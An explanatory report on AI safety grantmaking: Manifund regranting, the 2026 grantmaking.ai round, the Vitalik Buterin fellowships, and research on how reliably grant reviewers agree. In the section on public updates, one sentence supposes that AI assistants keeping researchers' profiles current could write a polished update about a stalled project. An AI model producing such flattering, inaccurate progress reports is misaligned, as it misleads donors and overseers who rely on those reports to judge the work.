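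The results would affect who gets money next. In 2026 Manifund set out to raise between $2 million and $5 million. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 regrantors with good records and $50,000 each to 20 others. It also invited people with at least $50,000, including staff at AI companies, to become regrantors of their own money. They would have more reason to choose carefully because the money was theirs, but Manifund would still have to make sure that a tax-deductible donation was not just a gift to a friend.

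## The 2026 grantmaking.ai round

In the summer of 2026, Anton Makiievskyi put up $1 million for work on existential risk from AI and had three of Manifund's regrantors judge the applications. Makiievskyi, who describes himself on Manifund as a "gambler", had already funded AI safety projects there. He gave $150,000 to a documentary and $62,600 across three editions of AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects together.

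The round was the first test of grantmaking.ai, a public database of people and projects that want funding. Matt Brooks, who leads the project, compared it to Crunchbase, a database of companies, in *We’re building grantmaking.ai* (2026). His team writes a first profile of each organisation or researcher from public sources, and its subjects can then take it over and add how long their money will last. Anyone can opt out. Brooks complained that every donor researches the same applicants from scratch, and that outsiders can't tell a fully funded project from one that needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. He also thought large funders were too slow, and that grants of $5,000 to $50,000 cost them too much to assess. BlueDot was already making grants within days that spring, but only up to $10,000.

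The rules come from the June announcement, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026). "X-risk" is short for existential risk.

| Design choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Speed | Priority for applications by 13 July, with decisions on a rolling basis until 28 July |
| Evaluators | Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, with comments from the public |
| Reporting | Brief public updates every quarter for the length of the project |
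| Career changes and exploratory work | Evaluators consider them on the basis of previous work |
| Other funding | Applicants update their project page if they receive money during the round |

Individuals could apply without a legal entity because Manifund handled the payments. The team set aside $100,000 for another purpose, which left $900,000, enough for 18 grants of the largest size or 180 of the smallest. The remit was broad. When a reader asked whether work on surviving an AI catastrophe counted as well as work on preventing one, forum member Mckiev, presumably Makiievskyi, couldn't think of any survival work that would not also reduce existential risk.

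### Four weeks from announcement to decision

Brooks announced the round on 29 June. If the evaluators kept to their schedule, anyone who applied on the last priority day would hear back within 15 days, compared with 44 days in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2025 trial.

The schedule combined features of a grant round and rolling applications. Evaluators could approve an obviously good project on 3 July without waiting for the deadline, and hold borderline ones until they had seen most of the competition. They had to guess what else would come in over only two weeks, instead of many months. Late applicants could still get whatever money remained, though it would have helped them to know how much was left.

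The short notice favoured people who already had a proposal. Applicants could import one from Manifund with a single click, according to *Find funding fast*, or paste in their answers from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's form. A newcomer with a full-time job had two weekends to write one from scratch. Short notice is a reasonable trade-off for a quick answer in a field where most deadlines come only a few times a year, but announcing the dates a month earlier would have taken the organisers little effort.

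The team also changed the software during the round. On 6 July Robi Rahman asked whether one person could submit several proposals, and Brooks made it possible within twelve hours. This helps applicants with two small projects, but anyone who proposes two full-time projects should have to say that they can do only one.

### Three evaluators and a hundred thousand dollars for commenters

Leech co-founded the research consultancy Arb Research and has a doctorate in AI. He asked for critiques, tests of AI systems, tools to improve human abilities, and "weird maybe-cool ideas". Kidd runs MATS, so he gets a close look at many new researchers. Abramovitch is a trader, poker player and forecaster who has given more than $1.5 million of his own money to causes he considers important.

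Abramovitch also has a public record as a regrantor. He supported Joseph Bloom in 2023 and joined Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume in giving $335,000 to Apollo Research. In *regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Manifund finds the Apollo grant less exciting than some of its others because larger funders had already given Apollo $2 million. The grant to Bloom is better evidence that Abramovitch can pick individuals, but it is only one case.

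Using known regrantors saved time and gave applicants some idea of who would judge them. It also added few new opinions, so a researcher whom all three had already passed over on Manifund had little reason to expect a different answer here. Brooks did not explain whether the evaluators would vote or whether each could approve a grant alone, which matters to anyone with an unusual idea. Kidd presumably knew some of the applicants from MATS. Brooks announced no rule on conflicts of interest, although Manifund's rules may have applied.

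The three evaluators all had other work and were probably short of time. If 200 people applied, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and each application took one evaluator an hour, they would have needed about 67 hours each, or 17 hours a week for four weeks. A second reader for every application would have doubled that.

The organisers hoped the public would help by commenting on applications, and set aside $100,000, a tenth of the budget, for the people who wrote the best comments. These commenters would receive the money as regranting budgets, which they could give away but not keep. If ten commenters shared the sum equally, each could make two $5,000 grants.

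Looking for evaluators this way takes few resources. Brooks regards the shortage of them as the field's main constraint, and hopes that people who write careful public reviews will go on to direct larger sums. A written comment shows how someone reasons about a real application, which a CV does not. But the most useful comment may be one that explains why a popular project will fail, and its writer risks annoying potential colleagues or employers, which someone who writes praise does not. Some commenters will also have applied for the same money, or will want a budget to fund a friend.

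Much depends on how the team chose the winners, which Brooks left open. Counting approving votes would reward comments that people already agreed with. It would be better to ask commenters for checkable predictions, such as whether a project will have released its code by January, and to give later budgets to those who were right.

### Judging newcomers by what they have already done

The evaluators would consider career changes and exploratory work on the basis of applicants' previous work. Manifund states this more strictly, asking that "prior accomplishments" justify the grant.

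The rule suits a fast round because an evaluator can read a paper or try out a piece of software in half an hour. Deciding whether someone without a record will become a good researcher takes interviews and references, and some referees don't reply within two weeks. The rule also gives commenters something to judge. Sempere found that the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees did better at work they had already tried, which further supports the rule.

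The rule favours people who have found time for AI safety in the evenings or between jobs, and established researchers who want to try something new. An exploratory plan is easier to accept from someone who has already abandoned one bad idea and finished a good one. The rule disadvantages people who are caring for children or working two jobs. It also disadvantages engineers whose best code belongs to their employer and officials whose best analysis is confidential, because they can't link to that work. Letting a former manager vouch for it privately would remove much of their disadvantage.

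A chemist with twenty published papers and nothing on AI could have read the rule to mean either that the papers were strong evidence of research ability or that they didn't count. BlueDot avoids this uncertainty by telling career changers that they can send comparable work from another field.

### Updates that anyone can read

With updates every three months in this round, a grantee on a six-month project would write about two, compared with 26 at BlueDot and one at Foresight. Three months is long enough to try an idea, see it fail and start on another before having to report. The interval therefore suits exploratory work by people with some experience, but a newcomer who makes a mistake in the second week may not get feedback on it until October.

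Because the updates are public, a donor considering a second grant can see what happened to the first, and a researcher can learn that someone has already tried a method. Sempere had too little information to judge six of the 23 grants he reviewed, and even two paragraphs every quarter would probably have given him enough.

Publicity also makes failure harder to admit, because a grantee in this round who reports being stuck is telling future employers and donors, whereas a BlueDot grantee tells only one adviser. Many will describe three unproductive months as a period of learning. The organisers could make honesty easier by asking every grantee what they tried that did not work, so that reporting failures looks normal. Brooks also imagines AI assistants that keep researchers' profiles up to date. These would save time, but they could also write a polished update about a stalled project.

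Brooks mentioned no penalty for missing an update, so the requirement mainly motivates people who hope for more money from the same donors. It also ends with the project, before anyone can know whether a career change lasted. One more update a year after the project ends would be more useful than several of the earlier ones.

### Other funding matters only until the decision

Applicants had to report other funding only while the round lasted, and no published rule required them to return money afterwards. For example, if a researcher asked for $40,000 to cover six months and another donor gave her $25,000 for the same work on 20 July, she would add this to her project page, and the evaluators could then offer the remaining $15,000. No money would have to be reclaimed, because the round would not yet have paid any out.

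If the other donor decides on 5 August, after the round has paid the full $40,000, the researcher owes this round no report. The last funder to decide is responsible for avoiding double payment, and it can do so by checking her public page, which shows the grant, before deciding whether she needs more. If it doesn't check, she could receive $65,000 for work that costs $40,000.

The arrangement is much simpler than Coefficient Giving's refunds. A grantee who finds a job in September can start immediately and keep the rest of the money, so they have no reason to delay. The round loses whatever it paid for the remaining months. That loss seems tolerable for grants of at most $50,000, but it would be harder to defend for a two-year grant.

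The rule on reporting other funding covers money already received but not pending applications, so two funders can approve the same budget in the same week. Brooks had written in April that profiles could show the status of people's applications to other funders, which would help if applicants filled it in. The rule's wording also varied. Brooks asked all applicants to report other funding, while Manifund describes this as a commitment by grantees. Only Brooks's version is sure to reach people before the evaluators decide, when the information can still change a grant.

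### Applying in public

In April, Brooks promised that all applications, reviews and decisions would be public. But by June, applicants could keep certain sensitive details private, and evaluators could make private comments that donors could ask the team to see.

Public applications can save a lot of repeated work. An applicant can answer a question about costs once, where every donor can read it, and a commenter may know that an earlier version of the project failed. Brooks particularly wanted to reach people who have between $100,000 and $10 million to give but no contacts in the field. An applicant rejected by the three evaluators may still find one of these donors. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* also lists grantmaking.ai as one of that platform's sources of applications.

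Public comments can also bring in money, as Manifund believes they did for Timaeus, but their effect depends heavily on who writes them. Praise from Kidd might attract a donor who would ignore an equally good argument from a stranger.

On 20 July, about a week before decisions were due, Ethan Cole warned that evaluators might be swayed by the first few comments or by familiar names. He suggested collecting their initial views privately, then recording how those views changed after the evaluators read the discussion. Brooks answered that the team had considered hiding evaluators' scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

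That decision could make the evaluators' majority judgment less accurate. If each of three evaluators judges a project correctly 70% of the time and they decide independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If two of them follow whoever scores first, the figure falls to 70%, the same as for a single evaluator. Real evaluators fall somewhere in between, and they can also improve by learning from each other, for example when one knows that the applicant's last project collapsed. Cole's proposal keeps that benefit, since evaluators would see everything after committing to a first score. It would also have shown how often discussion changed a decision, which is useful to know in a first test.

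Individuals have more to lose from publicity than organisations do. An engineer who publicly asks for money to leave a job may alert their employer. A public refusal can also hurt an applicant's reputation, even if the funder had only run out of money. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 of the 327 people and groups the Long-Term Future Fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023, about one in six, asked it not to publish a report on their grant. People who expect a refusal have even more reason to want privacy than these grantees did, and some of them will never apply.

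Brooks had acknowledged some of these risks in April, after Chris Leong asked what analysis of possible harms the team had done. Low-quality reviews could lead donors to fund harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people, and applicants might treat the platform as a popularity contest. The team had not yet decided how to handle negative comments, but was considering using an AI moderator or showing such comments only to verified funders. Brooks thought the problems were manageable.

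Showing criticism only to funders would spare applicants public embarrassment but prevent them from correcting any mistakes in it. It would be fairer to show a critical comment to the applicant first, allow a few days for a reply, and then show the comment to funders. The site could leave a refused application up only if the applicant wanted other donors to see it.

### When part of the money is no use

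A reader called enterthewoods described a problem that affects many career changers. The reader was volunteering on AI safety projects while working full-time and would leave the job only with enough money to live on, so a $5,000 grant would achieve nothing. The reader wanted donors to be able to make conditional pledges, payable only if other donors pledged enough and the applicant quit.

Brooks's simpler answer was to ask for the smallest amount that would make the move possible. Someone who needs $30,000 for six months sets that as the minimum and gets either all of it or nothing. Mckiev added that donors had no explicit way to coordinate on the platform, but that someone would probably fund a good application in full, since money seemed more plentiful than great applicants.

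The minimum works well when one funder can pay it. Donors don't waste $5,000 on somebody who will stay in their job, and applicants don't have to choose between resigning with too little money and returning a grant. But it gives applicants a reason to exaggerate their minimum, because evaluators can't offer $20,000 to a person who claims to need at least $30,000. Exaggerating is risky, though, because an evaluator who thinks the work is worth $25,000 will then refuse.

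A minimum alone is not enough for larger sums. At Brooks's example rate of $5,000 a month, the largest grant in the round would last ten months, so a person who needs $60,000 for a full year off could not get it from this round. Three donors might each give $20,000, but whoever pays first could lose the money if the others change their minds. Conditional pledges remove that risk because nobody pays until the total reaches $60,000. The pledges would need a deadline, or the applicant could spend months waiting for the last donor.

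The reader's other condition, that the applicant leave their job, is easy to add. Manifund could hold the money and sign an agreement to release it once the applicant has given notice. The applicant would then know before resigning that the money was there, and the donors would know what they were paying for.

The same reader had found that volunteering without pressure to publish or find a job let them think more freely. A grant with public updates would take away some of that freedom. Some people in this position may do better work by cutting their paid jobs to four days a week, and a grant of $5,000 to $10,000 might cover the lost pay for several months.

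### Results

Neither Brooks nor Manifund appears to have published a summary of the round. There are no public totals for applications or grants, and no announcement of whether the evaluators met the 28 July deadline. If they did, the first quarterly updates were due around the end of October, or later for grantees who started later. Those updates do not seem to have been collected anywhere. The organisers' claim to speed is therefore based on the schedule they announced.

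Brooks had hoped to follow a successful round with about $1 million a month. Before committing $12 million a year, a donor should at least know the median wait, how many grants went to people the evaluators had not met before, and how many projects have posted an update. The team could work these out from its own records in a day or two.

Because the applications are mostly public, an outsider could also try to compare funded applicants with refused ones, a comparison Sempere's review did not include. Refused applicants don't have to send the platform updates, though, so many would be hard to trace.

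## The Vitalik Buterin fellowships for PhD students and postdocs

The Vitalik Buterin fellowships pay PhD students for five years and postdocs for three, much longer than the grants in the grantmaking.ai round last. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, launched the fellowships in 2021 with money from Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

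Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said on its podcast that year that he wanted the fellowships to bring talented people into the field rather than to answer its technical questions. He thought the field already had a good deal of grant money but almost no professors. He hoped fellows would soon become professors or work at companies, and supervise newcomers in turn.

The fellowships are currently closed to applications. The Future of Life Institute decided not to accept applications in autumn 2026 and, according to its *Fellowships*, has no timetable for reopening while it reassesses the programme. The table gives the terms of the last cycle, taken from the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* and *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* and ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*.

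| | PhD students | Postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | five years, with a possible extension | three years, subject to annual renewal |
| Stipend | up to $40,000 a year | $80,000 a year |
| Tuition and fees | covered | not applicable |
| Research costs | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Deadline | 21 November 2025 | 5 January 2026 |

These stipend amounts apply at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and the institute adjusts them elsewhere. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* lists the research money as part of the annual funding, so a PhD student probably gets $10,000 each year rather than once. The stipends have not changed since *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021). If prices rose by 3% a year, $40,000 would buy about 11% less in 2025 than in 2021.

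### How the institute chooses fellows

The institute funds two kinds of research. The first analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and which research could make one less likely. The second is technical work that could help reduce the risk to extremely low levels if it succeeded, for example by finding out whether a system would behave dangerously in situations unlike those it was trained on. Research on preventing car crashes or making AI more capable does not count unless the applicant has a coherent plan for applying it to existential risk.

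An applicant could write such a plan for almost any topic, so a lot depends on how strictly evaluators judge it. They seem to have been lenient at first. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) describes one of the first fellows, Zhijing Jin, as working on language technology for social good and on connecting it with the study of causes.

That year, 25 outside academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoc from almost 100 applications. If three academics read each application, each had about 12 to read, compared with about 200 for each evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute does not mention interviews, so the decision probably rests on the written application and the references, which in 2021 could arrive a week after the deadline. Some of the academics best able to judge an application may also hope to supervise the applicant, who would be, as Tegmark put it,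 a "free grad student" for them. Evaluators should therefore not judge any application that names them as a possible supervisor.

PhD applicants also have to be admitted to a university. The institute reimburses shortlisted applicants for application fees at up to five programmes. Two fellows, Cynthia Chen and Zhijing Jin, mentioned an information session on research groups that suit this work when they promoted the next round. The reimbursement and the session are useful to someone whose university has nobody in the field.

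Even so, 11 of the 17 PhD fellows the institute lists are at Berkeley, Oxford or Stanford. *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute* found most of the applications outstanding, but noted that they too came mostly from a handful of universities. Changing how the panel chooses fellows would therefore not widen the range much. The institute would have to find promising students at other universities before the application deadline.

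### The university's part

To receive funding, a PhD student must be admitted to a programme and have a supervisor who confirms support for research on AI existential safety. According to *Welcome to Apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety*, a student with several supervisors needs a confirmation from each, and a student who changes supervisor needs a new confirmation. First-year students need only show that one suitable professor exists. A postdoc's mentor must promise in writing to support the research, provide office space and bring the fellow into the local research community.

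Fellows get the daily contact with experienced researchers that people on independent grants often lack. It is also easier for them than for BlueDot's grantees to admit they are stuck, because their supervisor doesn't work for the funder. However, the fellowship can be at risk if the supervisor leaves for a company or loses interest.

Universities add their own procedures. According to the University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, the university's office for outside grants manages postdoc applications and set its deadline for 19 December, 17 days before the institute's.

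### Annual reports and other money

PhD students send the institute a progress report of about one page by 1 July each year to show that they are still eligible. Postdocs need a satisfactory report to have their funding renewed. These requirements are lighter than BlueDot's weekly updates or Foresight Institute's milestones, so a fellow can spend most of a year on an idea that fails without explaining it to the funder every week.

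But a postdoc who learns in July that the funding will stop has perhaps two months before the new academic year, and most universities filled their posts long before July. A January report would give them time to look for another job. The institute has not published how often it refuses renewal, so a new postdoc can't tell how likely they are to be funded for the second and third years.

The institute considers other funding mainly at the application stage. Students already doing a doctorate have to explain how the fellowship would let them switch to AI safety research, or continue it when they have no other funding for it. New students don't have to show that they need the money. Strong computer science departments usually fund the students they admit, so for many new students the fellowship probably affects what they study more than whether they get a doctorate.

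Two funders can also support the same fellow. Open Philanthropy and the institute split the cost equally for people who held both a Buterin fellowship and an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship in 2022. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, tops up PhD students' existing stipends. Both approaches avoid paying twice without turning away good applicants who already have some funding. The institute does not publish a refund schedule like Coefficient Giving's or a rule on outside work, so a fellow who wants to take a paid internship should ask first.

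### A pledge about jobs at AI companies

The Future of Life Institute requires fellows to agree that if they join certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship, they will give half their gross pay to charity, including half of any bonuses and stock options. The rule covers companies that are racing to build AI at or beyond human level and are not pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and includes jobs on their safety teams. It considers taking such a job a net negative for humanity, whereas in 2021 Tegmark hoped that some fellows would work at companies.

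Suppose a former fellow earns $300,000 at one of these companies and pays tax at the illustrative 25%. After giving away $150,000, they keep $112,500 if the whole donation is tax-deductible and $75,000 if none of it is. A postdoc on $80,000 would keep $60,000. The pledge makes the company job much less attractive, but a former fellow could still afford to take it. The pledge does not specify when the donations end, or whether it covers internships during the doctorate or fellows who leave the fellowship early.

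The institute wants researchers without financial conflicts of interest. A student who hopes to join a company may avoid publishing work that embarrasses it, and the pledge reduces that temptation. But safety researchers at these companies can study models that outsiders cannot, and may influence how the companies train them. A financial stake might even help. One commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* thought employees would argue for caution more persuasively if they could tell colleagues that caution would cost them money too.

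The pledge probably affects who applies more than what fellows do afterwards, because anyone set on a company job has better-paid options. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* describes a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week, about five times the PhD stipend. Anthropic says more than 35% of that program's past fellows joined the company full-time.

### The fellows so far

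The counts below come from the Future of Life Institute's lists, including the one for its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*. This newer scheme gives PhD students the same money to study how the two countries could reduce the risks of their competition in AI. Its stated terms do not include the pledge.

| Class | Technical PhD | Technical postdoc | US-China governance PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
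| 2022 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 5 |

The yearly figures may be off by one because an earlier Future of Life Institute list placed Yawen Duan in the 2023 class at Cambridge, while the current list places him in the 2026 class at Oxford.

It is unclear why the technical classes became so small. A lack of money does not seem to be the reason. All 26 fellows would receive about $5.4 million in stipends over their full terms, before tuition and research costs, and the institute announced $25 million for the whole programme, which also covers other grants. Daniel Filan, who helped run the fellowships in 2021, did not expect to run out of money for really good applicants. There is also no general lack of interest in funded doctorates. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD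 Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, 35% more than the year before. The institute may have raised its standard, or its pledge may have put people off. Yearly application numbers would help to settle this.

Jin's career is closest to what Tegmark hoped for. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and the Future of Life Institute lists 11 papers under her lab, including tests of whether language models cooperate with one another. She was already well into her research career when she won the fellowship, so it is hard to tell how much of this she would have done without it. Three other members of the first class, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of training AI with human feedback. The institute lists no results for the postdocs.

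A student who started in 2022 has funding until 2027, so it is too early to count how many fellows stay in the field. The panel's runners-up from 2022 would make a good comparison group. Many presumably did a doctorate too, and a search of their publications would show whether they moved to other subjects.

### Several years or several people

Five years of stipends cost $200,000, enough for about three of BlueDot's career transition grants at their average size. A funder could instead use that sum to pay three people $40,000 each for a year, then support the best of them for another two years at the same rate. It would choose that person based on a year's work rather than a proposal. But the other two would lose their income after a year, and nobody could plan a doctorate around the money. Someone with a good job would also be less likely to leave it for a one-in-three chance of funding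 beyond the first year.

Long-term funding is most valuable for research that has to go through a bad stretch before it succeeds. Joe Collman, whom the Long-Term Future Fund paid one grant at a time, might have worked differently with five years of funding. Long-term funding is also easier to give to students than to independent researchers, because a university will notice if a student disappears. The Long-Term Future Fund once did this with a single grant. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $250,000 for Amon Elders to do a doctorate in computer science focused on AI safety.

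The main drawback of the long design is delay. Someone who decides in December to enter the field must wait eleven months for the next deadline, if there is one, and start the following September, 21 months after the decision. Money for experiments is also tight. Anthropic gives each of its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, which is more than a Buterin fellow's research fund for both travel and computing, although a university may have machines a student can use.

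### Is a doctorate still worth it?

Supporters of the PhD say that a student with guaranteed funding and a hands-off supervisor can work on almost anything, and has time to try two or more ambitious ideas. Sceptics reply that this works only for people who can ignore what everyone around them thinks, including the professor who pays them. The Buterin fellowships answer part of that objection because the professor doesn't pay the student, though the student still needs the professor's references.

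The more serious objection is that the work may come too late. Suppose a student does half as much useful research each year during a five-year doctorate as they would in a job, and one and a half times as much afterwards, because they know more and can supervise others. Their total output catches up with what they would have produced in the job ten years after the doctorate begins. If the important decisions about AI come sooner than that, the job would have been the better choice. But if students do as much useful research as employees, the doctorate is ahead from the sixth year.

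So the disagreement depends on how soon the research has to be ready and how much of it students do before they graduate. In 2021, Tegmark was thinking in decades and cited surveys in which most AI researchers expected machines to match the human mind within that time. The Future of Life Institute still says AI safety research "may take decades" to complete. Anyone who now expects the decisive period within five years should be much less willing to fund a first-year student. The institute has not said whether this was a reason for its pause.

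Critics also worry that a thesis topic will be obsolete before the student finishes. That is a problem for students whose supervisors hold them to the original plan, but the fellowship ties them only to a broad field. Anwar's topics in 2022 included how to keep an AI agent from affecting its surroundings too much. A year later he was writing about training with human feedback, which had become central to commercial chatbots.

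Employers' requirements also matter for newcomers. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a doctorate or machine learning experience, and more than 80% of one early group produced papers. BlueDot generally refuses to fund degrees, while Coefficient Giving will pay for graduate study with one-off grants. An engineer who wants to run experiments on current models can probably start sooner without a doctorate. A doctorate makes more sense for people who want to become professors, since universities seldom hire professors without one, and for theorists who need years of mathematics before they can contribute.

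If the institute reopens the fellowships, it could begin with students who are two or three years into a doctorate in another area of computer science. They already have a university place and a supervisor, and could start safety research within months. They also don't have to wait for an admissions season, so the institute could accept their applications throughout the year.

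## What studies of research grants in other fields found

The Buterin fellowships are based partly on the idea that researchers do better work when they have several years of funding and the freedom to fail. Economists and sociologists have tested that idea, along with most of the other choices a funder makes, in fields where funders have records of thousands of applications. They studied trained academics almost exclusively and measured their success mainly by papers, citations and later grants. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much a project reduces existential risk. The results are therefore a better guide to how applicants and evaluators behave than to which AI safety grants do the most good.

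### Years of funding and room to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, funds biomedical scientists rather than projects. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years, was lenient at the first renewal, and kept funding them for about two years if it dropped them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, funds specified projects and is much less forgiving at renewal. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared changes in the output of 73 HHMI investigators with changes in the output of 393 scientists who had won well-known early-career prizes, giving more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators.

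One study estimated that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also moved further into new topics and produced more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. The increase in both successes and failures is what one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

HHMI also gave its investigators a lot of money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. For AI risk, the study supports long, loosely supervised grants to researchers who have already done excellent work. It is little help in deciding whether to give five years of funding to an engineer who has never done research. The phase-out payments would be simpler to copy. A promise of six more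 months' pay would make it easier for a Buterin postdoc to start a risky project.

### How far reviewers agree

Funding people on their promise requires evaluators who can recognise it. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated NIH's review procedure with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. Reviewers who read the same application did not agree about its quality. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer consistently gave lower scores to applications in which they had listed more weaknesses, but reviewers differed over how low a score a given number of weaknesses deserved.

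Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it did not make separate panels agree with each other. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After panels met, it was 0.67 within a panel but −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications. When a fund's evaluators all agree by the end of a meeting, there is therefore less reason for confidence in their decision than there may seem to be. This supports Ethan Cole's suggestion, made during the grantmaking.ai round, to collect evaluators' scores before they see anyone else's.

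The applications in Pier's study were unusually alike in quality, though. NIH had funded every one of them, either at once or after revision. Reviewers who can't reliably rank strong applications may still be able to tell them from weak ones, but the study didn't include weak applications to test this.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used a similar pool of applications but many more reviewers. 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, all of which NIH had eventually funded too, and each application got about 26 reviews. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. The average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken 12 reviewers.

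Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, possibly because they could count publications and past grants. They agreed much less about whether the research was important, and it would have taken 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on that question. These results only partly support judging applicants by their record, as BlueDot and the grantmaking.ai round do. Evaluators will probably agree more about a record than about a plan, but Forscher and colleagues point out that reviewers who use a shortcut can agree without identifying the best science.

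*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids the narrow pool of applications by including reviews of those that failed. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Forscher's result implies about 0.08, so reviewers look two to four times as reliable when the pool has a realistic mix of applications. Averaging the three to five reviews that each application typically received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

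Specialists in the Norwegian study disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, while reviewers responsible for an in-depth assessment disagreed roughly 6% less. Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that time and effort reduce disagreement more dependably than expertise. Both effects are small. Specialists may also disagree because they notice problems that others miss, and for an AI safety fund, noticing that a project could do harm matters more than agreeing on a score. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing them would do little to reduce it.

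Reviewers find it easier to recognise a weak application than to pick the best of the strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones, partly because the fundable range on the scoring scale was much narrower. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, found high agreement among reviewers of applications to a large European Union programme, both before and after they discussed each application, usually in groups of three.

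AI safety funds receive applications from complete beginners and from well-known researchers, so their evaluators probably agree on many of the rejections. They may agree less than medical reviewers do about the other applications, because the field has no settled view of which research matters.

### What disagreement means near the cut-off

Low reliability matters most to applicants near the funding cutoff. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, treat each score as an application's true quality plus random error, both following a bell curve. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *J* reviews has reliability *Jr* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*r*). For NIH applications from 2014 to 2016, *r* was 0.34 and the average number of reviewers was 2.79, so the average score had a reliability of 0.59. NIH funded the top 18% of applications. Bartoš and Martinková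 calculate that about 40% of the winners, or seven of the 18 in a pool of 100 applications, were not in the top 18% by true quality.

The same model gives the chances of individual applicants. The table assumes that 18 of 100 applicants win, and ranks them by true quality.

| True rank among 100 | One reviewer | About three reviewers, as at NIH | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 42% | 54% | 74% |
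| 15th | 35% | 43% | 53% |
| 21st | 29% | 32% | 33% |
| 50th | 13% | 8% | 1% |

A perfect panel would always fund the 15th-best application and never the 21st-best. In the model, with NIH's number of reviewers, the 15th-best has a 43% chance of being funded and the 21st-best has a 32% chance. The real error is probably larger, because true quality in the model is whatever reviewers would agree on. If they all overrate applicants from famous universities, that bias isn't counted as error.

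However, an error near the cutoff often matters little, since the 21st-best project may be nearly as good as the 15th. Compared with choosing at random, one reviewer achieves 58% of the improvement in average quality that a perfect panel would, three achieve 77% and ten achieve 92%. The second and third reviewers therefore add more than the next seven. If each review takes an hour and costs $100, two extra reviews of 100 applications cost $20,000. That is easy to justify for 18 grants of $40,000, but it is a third of the total value of 18 of BlueDot's rapid grants at their average size. The percentages assume that quality follows a bell curve. If one project in a hundred does most of the good, as many AI safety funders believe, missing it matters far more.

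Disagreement among reviewers is also a reason to have several funders. If three funders each use one independent reviewer and accept 18% of applications, the 10th-best applicant has an 80% chance of persuading at least one of them, compared with 42% if there is only one funder. The chance for the 50th-best rises from 13% to 34%. A single refusal is weak evidence against a project, unless the funder was acting on a specific warning. The S-process and regranting allow a project to be funded because one evaluator loves it. The calculation shows that such evaluators will choose different projects, but it doesn't justify funding their favourites, and none of these studies tested whether one person's favourites turn out better than a committee's.

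### Winning or narrowly losing

Applicants just above and just below the funding line should be much alike, because luck plays a large part in which side they land on. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups to estimate what winning a grant changes. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) did this in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, using a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 to people who have recently finished a doctorate. The Matthew effect is the tendency for people who have succeeded to succeed again, partly because of their earlier success.

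| Later outcome | Narrowly won | Narrowly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next, mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won that grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

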